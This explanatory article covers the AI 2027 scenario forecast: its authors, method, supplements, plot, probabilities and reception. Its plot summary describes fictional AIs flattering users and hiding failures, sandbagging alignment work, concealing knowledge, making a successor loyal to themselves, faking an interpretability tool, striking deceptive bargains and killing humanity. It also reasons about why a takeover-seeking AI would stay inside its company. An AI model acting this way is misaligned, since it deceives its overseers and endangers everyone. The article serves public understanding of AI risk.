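# AI 2027: The AI Futures Project's Scenario Forecast as Public Communication

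## Who wrote AI 2027, and why as a story?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence, supported by five research supplements. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research and overtake humans at every intellectual task around the end of 2027. Depending on one decision late that year, they then either kill almost everyone or remain under the control of a few people.

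Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027. They wanted a wide readership and got one that included the US vice president, JD Vance. They also drew a good deal of criticism for the dates, the calculations behind them, and the presentation of research as something close to fiction.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Lifland defined superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the story, superintelligence follows AGI within months because the AIs do the research that produces their successors.

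An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen even when developers are careful, because they do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They train a neural network on text and feedback, then observe what it does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that writes down the principles its AI should follow and trains the AI on them. The company cannot confirm that the training worked, because an honest AI and one that has only learned to please its graders can look the same on every test it runs.

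A forecast attaches a probability or a range to a claim, such as a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. A narrative scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to argue about but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

The other distinction is between a median date and a modal date. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the most likely year. For AGI the two can be years apart, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. The numbers below are invented.

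| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

This forecaster's modal year is 2027, but her median, the point where the running total passes 50%, falls early in 2030. She thinks it 77% likely that 2027 will end without AGI. She could write an honest story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while betting that it won't arrive by the end of that year. Kokotajlo was in a milder version of this position at the launch, when his median had moved to 2028 but his modal year was still 2027.

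### The 2021 post

Much of the attention AI 2027 received on publication was due to a blog post Kokotajlo had written almost four years earlier. In August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, he wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) for a workshop on short fictional futures, or "vignettes". He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He noted that most stories are written the other way round, by an author who knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. He admitted to making up a lot of detail and expected reality to diverge from his story quickly.

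Kokotajlo's post appeared fifteen months before ChatGPT. In it, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and 2023 brings a wave of hype and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls in 2024. By 2025, interest has moved from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer, in what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, where several AI processes pass notes to themselves and to one another. Today people would call these reasoning models and agents. In 2026, he wrote, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned".

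In February 2025, Jonny Spicer (2025) graded 35 predictions from the post for the years 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Predictions about technology were more accurate than those about society.

Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then Kokotajlo's colleague. Some of the predictions were also easy, such as "the hype is building." But every prediction Spicer marked as plainly wrong was one he had rated as speculative or harder, so Kokotajlo's clear errors were not on the easy ones.

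Kokotajlo got several predictions wrong. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate ideological territories, one of them a "Christian Coalition" network that Mormons had built. He told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had basically got this wrong, though he remains unsure how much covert influence there is. He agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He had predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He had also expected AI agents to emerge from training language models on games, with expert play at the board game Diplomacy as the milestone for 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but the agents came from training on coding, mathematics and web research. The American chip controls arrived in late 2022, well before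 he had predicted.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right." He took this back in the next line, but his corrected verdict was still strong praise. Very few people in 2021 were describing chatbots, reasoning models and agents in roughly the right order and close to the right years. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact dates.

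But the post stops in 2026, before AGI. It is good evidence that he can reason from existing technology to the next few products, but much weaker evidence that he can predict what happens once AIs do the research themselves, which is most of the plot of AI 2027. He partly accepts this, and told Collier that the newer scenario is probably harder to get right because it covers more technological transitions than the old one, though in fewer years.

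### The people

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its governance team about a year after the post. He had promised to continue the story past 2026 until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he did not publish the continuation. Alexander says this was because the job limited what Kokotajlo could say in public. But Kokotajlo wrote in a launch note, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had "chickened out".

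Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, complaining that the company was putting products ahead of safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares, although he kept them in the end. That June he joined other former employees in an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation. The episode made him known outside the forecasting world, and it mattered to donors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave a token sum through the AI Futures Project's (2025) funding page, listed Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower among his reasons for expecting the group to get public attention.

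The nonprofit registered in October 2024 as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Its funding is charitable. It received about $760,000 in 2024, according to tax data compiled by Siviq. The AI Futures Project says its money since then has come mainly from Survival and Flourishing Fund grants and gifts from one large donor.

The AI Futures Project had five officers in its first year. Kokotajlo was executive director. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND and had earlier worked on the AI research assistant Elicit. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and knew about chips. Jonas Vollmer, who did not write any of the scenario, ran operations and communications. By late 2026 the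 staff had grown to seven and no longer included Vollmer.

Scott Alexander, the group's best-known writer, was never on staff but volunteered part-time from October 2024. He writes Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog that succeeded his Slate Star Codex. He modestly compared his part in promoting the scenario to that of a Hollywood actor who helps a famine expert get a hearing.

### Drafting

Work on the scenario began before the organisation existed. Lifland told Filan that he wrote a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and that many of its features remained in the published text. Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and nine more months of work followed.

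Kokotajlo used the same method as in 2021, this time with a team. In the preface to the PDF edition, he and his colleagues describe asking themselves over and over "what would happen next". They started from the present day and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. They then wrote the next period on the assumption that the first had happened, and continued this way until the story ended. They threw the draft away and started again many times. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending, and they reached the race ending, in which the company keeps going and the AIs kill almost everyone.

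A story that included only the most likely event for each month would be too tame. Lifland gave Filan the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The better guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so a story with no such event is probably wrong. The team never settled on an exact rule for handling this. They tried to give their best guess on the large questions (when, how fast, whether the AIs are misaligned, how far governments step in) and filled in the rest with specifics they knew to be individually unlikely. Lifland now thinks they included too few surprises.

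After writing the first ending, the authors went back to a point late in the story and wrote a second one in which the company slows down. They wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they thought a single ending might make them look surer of it than they were. Lifland said they tried for some time to write a version with enough delay to solve alignment even if the problem proved hard, but they could not find a course of international politics that would allow such a delay and still seem realistic to them. The published slowdown ending therefore depends on a pause of a few months being enough.

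Everyone worked on most things, with some division of labour. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the broad narrative. Lifland and Larsen worked on every part of the story. Towards the end, Larsen did much of the drafting while Lifland focused on forecasting when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards. Dean, who was part-time for most of the project, handled computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several complete drafts, including the last. The website's credit line reads "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of why the scenario succeeded.

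Outsiders also shaped the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues report about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act as governments, companies and AIs. They also received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions hundreds of reviewers and thanks some by name, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. Those named read a draft but did not necessarily agree with it. One early adviser, David Abecassis, wrote his own alternative branch.

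Austin Chen, who approved the group's appeal on the donation site Manifund, commented there that an early version of AI 2027 had not impressed him because both the writing and the site design had "too many cooks in the kitchen". He thought the launch version was much better.

### The website and the supplements

Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, designed and built the website. Its most distinctive feature is a panel beside the text that shows estimates about the state of the world, which change as the reader scrolls from one month to the next. The PDF instead puts a small chart in the margin of each chapter. Footnotes and expandable boxes contain technical explanations that would have slowed the story down.

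The story has five supplements, which the AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents as support for forecasts that the main text could not fully justify. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many readers had missed them, and wrote that they turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates for some of the work, and Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines supplement with Lifland.

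The team mostly built the models and wrote the story at the same time, rather than writing the story afterward to illustrate the models' results. The connection between model and story varies considerably between supplements.

| Supplement | What it supports in the story | How it fed the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | AIs trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4; hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027 | The team did most of this early and carried the numbers straight over |
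| Timelines | AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027 | Mostly later work; it explains the authors' reasoning and did not set the date |
| Takeoff | About a year from superhuman coding to superintelligence | Mostly later work; it helped to space the milestones |
| AI goals | Superhuman AIs with goals their developers did not intend | The team listed hypotheses and gave the AIs the one they found likeliest |
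| Security | China's theft of an AI model; leaks of research secrets | It confirmed that the theft was plausible and changed little |

The timelines row is the most relevant to later criticism. The year 2027 originally came from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland told Filan the intuition behind it was that AIs were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, that developers had barely begun to train them on such tasks, and that AIs seemed likely to master every existing benchmark by the end of 2027. The quantitative model came afterwards. When it and other evidence moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028, the team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still his most likely year and moving every event would have required a lot of rewriting. Alexander told his readers on launch day that it would have been "annoying to change".

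### The authors' reasons

Kokotajlo told Collier that he encourages everybody to make ordinary probability forecasts and regards scenarios as a complement to them. His and his co-authors' first argument for the format is that it is concrete. People argue about the future of AI in phrases like "fast takeoff" or "multipolar world" (one with many rival powers), and often talk past one another. If each side wrote down the story it had in mind, they could see where the stories differ. Lifland complained that many people said AI might take over but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. Alexander's announcement acknowledged two earlier scenarios, but he thought AI 2027 was more detailed and showed more of its evidence.

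The authors also say that they learn from the writing. Working through a scenario can show that each step toward an absurd-sounding outcome makes sense, or expose plot holes in a reasonable-sounding one that nobody manages to fix. It can also raise new questions. In his 2021 post, Kokotajlo put chatbots into millions of homes and then had to decide what they would say when people asked whether they had feelings, which he had not thought about until then. Another example, from AI 2027 itself, is the team's failure to write a comfortable slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting how superhuman AI would go "an impossible task", and compare their work to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which are worth playing even though no one expects the real war to follow the script.

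The dates and numbers also create a record. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that by "sticking our necks out" and getting others to publish their disagreements, they make it possible to look back in a few years and see who was right. The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. It also invited people who disagreed to bet. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *daniel kokotaljo*, that the team hoped many others would write scenarios of their own. He had been more defensive in 2021, when he told future critics to hold his mistakes against him only if they could produce an equally detailed story from the same year that had done better.

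Another reason to write a story, Lifland told Filan, is that a scenario is more compelling to read to the end than an abstract argument and makes the subject feel more pressing and real. In its funding appeal, the group described who most needed to feel that. Many people in influential positions, it wrote, were barely paying attention to AGI, and even those who worked on the problem full-time made foreseeable mistakes, such as overlooking what AI companies might do with systems they used only internally. Alexander hoped the scenario would make AGI within three to five years seem plausible or, failing that, get people to say exactly where they disagreed. The website's front page, however, disclaims any "recommendation or exhortation" and gives the goal as predictive accuracy.

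## What happens in the story, and how likely did its authors think each part was?

The story begins in mid-2025, a few months after publication, with AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet but often bungle the job. The better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents are more useful and sometimes save a programmer days of work. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the mid-2025 agents a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70%.

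### OpenBrain and its agents

By late 2025 the fictional company OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres. The authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they put its competitors 3 to 9 months behind. Its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional.

AI 2027 measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. OpenBrain uses 10²⁷ to train its public model, Agent-0, 50 times as much. A chart on Kokotajlo and colleagues' website gives 4 × 10²⁷ for the next model, Agent-1, or 200 times GPT-4. The new data centres will be able to handle a run of 10²⁸. AI 2027 calls this a thousand times GPT-4, but by its own figures it is 500 times, a difference that doesn't affect the plot. In a reply to a reader on LessWrong, Kokotajlo and colleagues assigned the 10²⁸ run to an early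 version of Agent-2, in late 2026.

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research, so that each model helps produce the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. AI 2027 calls this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the authors estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times faster.

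| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

For most people, 2026 is still fairly normal. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, the stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research and to concentrate new chips at a huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

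Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, and OpenBrain never stops training it. The company's safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection, although the tests can't show whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. They use an insider's credentials to copy a 4% fragment from each of 25 servers in less than two hours. In response, the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

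In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help make two breakthroughs. The first lets an AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of English. This "neuralese" carries far more information than words, but humans can't read it. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets the model think about a problem for a long time, trains a new version to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process. The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the company can, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments need computing time and Agent-3 is not yet good at deciding which ones to run.

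By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. At this point 60% of the public disapproves of the company and 25% approves. In August the White House, now thinking in terms of an arms race, draws up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and asks the Pentagon for options to attack China's data centres.

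### The memo and the vote

All this time, the safety team has been unable to tell whether its training works. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures. As training goes on, the team catches it doing this less often, either because it has become more honest or because it lies better.

In September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies run at around 50 times human speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders could not tell whether it was honest or only appeared to be. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it treats its other instructions as annoying constraints, much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations. When OpenBrain has it design a successor,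 Agent-5, it plans to make that model loyal to Agent-4.

The researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make them worse, unless they had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover in copies whose work has nothing to do with either. Neither finding is proof, but the safety team writes a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. DeepCent is only two months behind, so doing this could lose the company its lead.

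In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and government officials join OpenBrain's executives on an Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In November, Agent-4 completes Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is superintelligent by December.

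Agent-5 stays in its data centre, where it gives excellent advice, makes itself indispensable to officials, and builds a fake tool for reading AI minds that reports Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

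Life then improves for a while. During 2028 the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and people are happy to be replaced. Each country's AI warns its generals about the other's weapons, so both governments set up special zones where AIs direct the building of factories and robots. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want both nations to flourish. Both AIs are misaligned. They proposed the bargain as a deception, and Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between their goals that ignores human interests. By 2030 its factories need the land people live on. In the middle of that year it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers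 them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, and the Earth fills with laboratories and data centres, some staffed by bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves".

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies from different weeks about the same piece of work. Because the copies can't coordinate their stories, they tell contradictory lies. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read an AI's internals and was hiding this to use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

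Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, so the researchers can read any plotting it does. It is still misaligned and much weaker, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70 by that point. The researchers try one training method after another and read its reasoning to check the results. In January 2028 they get Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the president has shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and had most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

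This ending also includes a bargain with China. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its government. The two AIs write a public peace treaty and a private agreement that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent's AI the rest. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while the Chinese government learns only about the public treaty. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have spent years planning, and most countries join a world government that has United Nations branding but is controlled by the United States. Poverty disappears, many diseases become curable, and people begin to settle the solar system.

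The AIs answer to the Oversight Committee, which now consists of five to ten technology executives and about as many government officials, including the president. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues decline to say whether the members give up their control of the AIs. Some might insist on doing so, or tell Congress if their colleagues plotted to keep control. Others might fear what a superintelligent investigator would find in their pasts. The authors expect the members to have fought over this among themselves in 2028, out of public view. Lifland conceded to Filan that even this ending "maybe doesn't end great".

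### What the authors were forecasting

Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs site Lawfare in 2026 that at each point the team had written what it thought was most likely to happen next. Lifland made a weaker claim to Filan, saying that the timing, misalignment and government involvement were best guesses but the other details were individually unlikely.

The AI's goals are his main example. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, sorted the possibilities for Agent-3 into six groups:

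- the goals in the company's written principles
- the goals its developers had in mind, where these differ from the written ones
- a distorted version of either
- reward itself, meaning high scores in training
- stand-ins that went along with high scores in training, including things useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power
- something else, perhaps absorbed from the text the AI learned from

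The team chose the fifth, in which AIs that first seek knowledge and influence as a means to finish their tasks come to want them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, though he wasn't sure of the figure. That fits Kokotajlo's description, since with this many candidates the best guess can easily have a probability of 20%. Lifland could also think misalignment likely, because several of the other candidates would count as misaligned too, and their probabilities add up.

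The judgment that the AIs would be misaligned at all rests on less evidence than the timing does. The team could base the timing on trends and, eventually, a quantitative model, however sound that was, but for alignment it had only the list of goals and some whiteboard sessions. When Filan asked how they had settled on misalignment, Lifland said it was probably the team's median view when they started, and that he himself is "generally confused" about the chances of alignment going well. He would like a proper forecast but doubts that a model would help much until someone has a better theory of how training produces goals. So the assumption that decides whether humanity survives is mostly the team's prior opinion. They were open about this, but someone who reads only the main story could easily miss it.

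The extinction is even less certain. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He reasons that keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so even a faint concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. The authors also say they thought little about why the AI waits until 2030. They are more committed to the claim that humans lose control for good around the end of 2027, which leaves their fate afterwards open. Nearly everything in the race ending before its last page would also fit an AI that took over and then spared everyone.

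Several other prominent features are filling, or close to it:

- **One company far ahead.** When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to lead, and the team assumed this would continue. By publication they could see the race tightening, but changing it would have affected every later chapter. Lifland now thinks a close race more likely, and that they could have foreseen it.
- **Neuralese.** Kokotajlo and colleagues say the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English. Humans would then catch misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".
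- **The detection of Agent-4.** They thought it very plausible that nobody would notice its scheming.
- **The safety techniques.** Lifland calls these an existence proof, something that could happen and that he is willing to defend, with no confidence that it will.

The authors do have an argument for keeping Agent-4 inside the company. In many earlier takeover stories, the AI escapes. Kokotajlo has long held that a smart AI would stay, and Lifland explained why to Filan. An escaped AI would have few chips to run on, since the leading companies control most of them, and people would unite against it if anyone noticed. By staying, it would keep the company's computing power and soon gain the government's trust. Lifland acknowledged that escape would make more sense for an AI that could not pass its goals on to its successor.

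The authors also trust the early chapters much more than the later ones. They say that up to the end of 2026 they were mostly extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development, and the trends are no longer straight. In the story, it takes a year to get from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses humans at everything. That was roughly their median guess, but they thought it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In the part after the committee's vote, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

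### Why there are two endings, and how much luck the second needs

The two endings are different kinds of forecast. The race ending is the continuation the authors found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely happen if humans did stay in control, so it is their best guess at what success would look like, whether or not success is likely. Lifland told Filan that the exercise was useful because it showed which decisions separated the two outcomes.

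The AI Futures Project wanted a version in which humans had much longer than a few months to solve alignment, but the published text shows why it couldn't write one. With China's DeepCent only two months behind, a long American pause would give China the lead unless China paused too. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a mutual halt, a joint research project and an international inspectorate in December 2027. Technology to check compliance is already in development. But neither government wants to be seen to give in, and neither believes the checks would detect cheating, so they do nothing.

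Without a treaty, many things have to go right. One changed vote would have tied the committee, and two would have reversed its decision. The copies of Agent-4 have to contradict each other, and a few months of trial and error have to produce an AI that really is aligned. OpenBrain builds Safer-4 even though AIs wrote most of its safety case, the company cannot check that case, and some of the researchers beg for more time. China has to refrain from starting a war after the president rejects a compromise in favour of outright victory, and nobody on the committee can stage a coup.

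Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the ending as muddling through with "a combination of luck, rude awakenings, pivots", a great deal of technical work, and good people winning power struggles. They call its technical assumptions optimistic and say they would not recommend it as a plan, though they think voting to slow down is better than voting to race. Lifland's summary was that humanity "barely got by". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen used to work, was harsher. It praised the scenario as a whole but found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown and considered the race ending the scenario's only realistic path.

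## Who read it, and what influence on officials can be shown?

AI 2027 got far more attention than a forecast from a small nonprofit usually does. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, wrote about it the day it came out. Kokotajlo and Alexander gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Over the next few weeks, Kokotajlo appeared on Roose's podcast, *Hard Fork*, and on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and he and Lifland talked to Lawfare. Vox ran an article on how realistic the forecast was. A week after the launch, the conservative magazine *City Journal* published a rebuttal by Brian Chau, who argued that apocalyptic predictions about AI had no basis in reality.

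### The audience

Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. Members of the team also gave talks at Harvard, at OpenAI, and at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington. These audience figures are the team's own. The visitor count includes people who stopped early, and nobody knows how many read to the end.

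The AI Futures Project warned in its launch announcement, *Our first project*, that summaries of the scenario "don't really do it justice", because the point was to work things out step by step. But most people who know the story probably know it from a summary. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova went over the plot on their podcast, *Risky Business*, and one YouTuber recapped it page by page. The biggest retelling was *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a film released in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems.

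The film's makers had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by December 2025, according to a retrospective by 80,000 Hours (2025), and more than 10 million by March 2026, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026) in *New Video*.

| Audience | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the AI 2027 website | Almost 1 million | First weeks after 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
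| Views of the Patel interview | 166,000 | First weeks after 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Views of the 80,000 Hours film | 8.9 million | December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| Hours people spent watching the film | 1.4 million | December 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| Views of the 80,000 Hours film | Over 10 million | March 2026 | Messinger and Floyd |

The film's ten million views can't be compared directly with the one million people who visited the website, but the gap is wide enough that the film must have reached many people who never opened it. Dividing the hours watched by the views gives an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the running time. That is respectable for a YouTube film about AI policy, though it means that the typical viewer left long before the end.

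Some of this success was due to the film-makers. They spent about $160,000, including staff time, hired a professional crew, and kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the release. 80,000 Hours also promoted the film in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. But the subject itself seems to have drawn viewers too. 80,000 Hours pointed to a BBC World Service video on AI 2027 that did unusually well for the BBC, and to one by a YouTuber called Mithuna that got 8.1 times her average audience. The same crew's next film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views by December. It had been out for three months less, so the comparison is rough. Still, views of both films had mostly tailed off by then, and on most days after the second came out, more people watched the first.

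80,000 Hours, which made the film, had no good data on who was watching or whether it changed their behaviour. Of the viewers who clicked a rating button, 97.3% liked the film. Those who complained in the comments mostly found it speculative, alarmist or too focused on rivalry between the United States and China. These reactions don't show whether the film changed anyone's opinion. The organisation guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. When a reader who evaluates animal charities commented that a beautiful film with a huge audience "does not equal changing the path we're on", the film-makers replied that she was basically right and that this was the biggest open question for their team.

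### What Vance said

The claim that US vice president JD Vance read AI 2027 rests on one sentence. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, *Interesting Times*. His next guest was Vance, whom he met in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration. Their conversation, published on 21 May as The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), is mostly about religion, immigration and trade, and AI comes up only late in it.

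Douthat asked Vance how likely it was that AI would bring a profound economic revolution while Vance was in office. He mentioned that his last guest had prophesied imminent doom, and also asked about the downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale". Vance discussed jobs first and was fairly relaxed about them. He said people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but there are more tellers now than there were then. He also said truck drivers might get more sleep and better wages. When Douthat remarked that this was a prediction of relatively slow change, Vance agreed.

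He was more worried about AI's other effects. Young people already struggle to date and marry, he said, and a chatbot built to keep them hooked could make ordinary human company seem unsatisfying. He also raised the possibility of a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account is safe, and of AI-driven trouble in space that knocks out communications. Then he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat told him that if he had read the paper, he had got the gist, and moved on to his last question about AI.

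Vance never named AI 2027, but he very likely meant it, since Kokotajlo had just been on the show and was known for AI 2027. In that sentence, Vance did not say when he read it, whether he read all of it, who gave it to him, or what he thought of it. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), the page that launched the film, says only that Vance "claims to have read the report".

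Judging by his other answers, Vance doesn't seem to have taken much from AI 2027. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's researchers have nothing left to contribute by June 2027, while Vance would still be in office. A reader who found this persuasive would be unlikely to bring up bank tellers, as Vance did. His fears about hacking do overlap with the story, in which Agent-2 may be able to break into servers and copy itself. But his longest and most heartfelt answer was about teenagers and chatbots, which has little to do with the plot. He may have read it and thought its timeline much too fast, only skimmed it, or found it more convincing than a politician would want to say on the record.

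Douthat's last question was whether the US government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. This is nearly the choice the Oversight Committee faces in the story. Vance answered, "I don't know". If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

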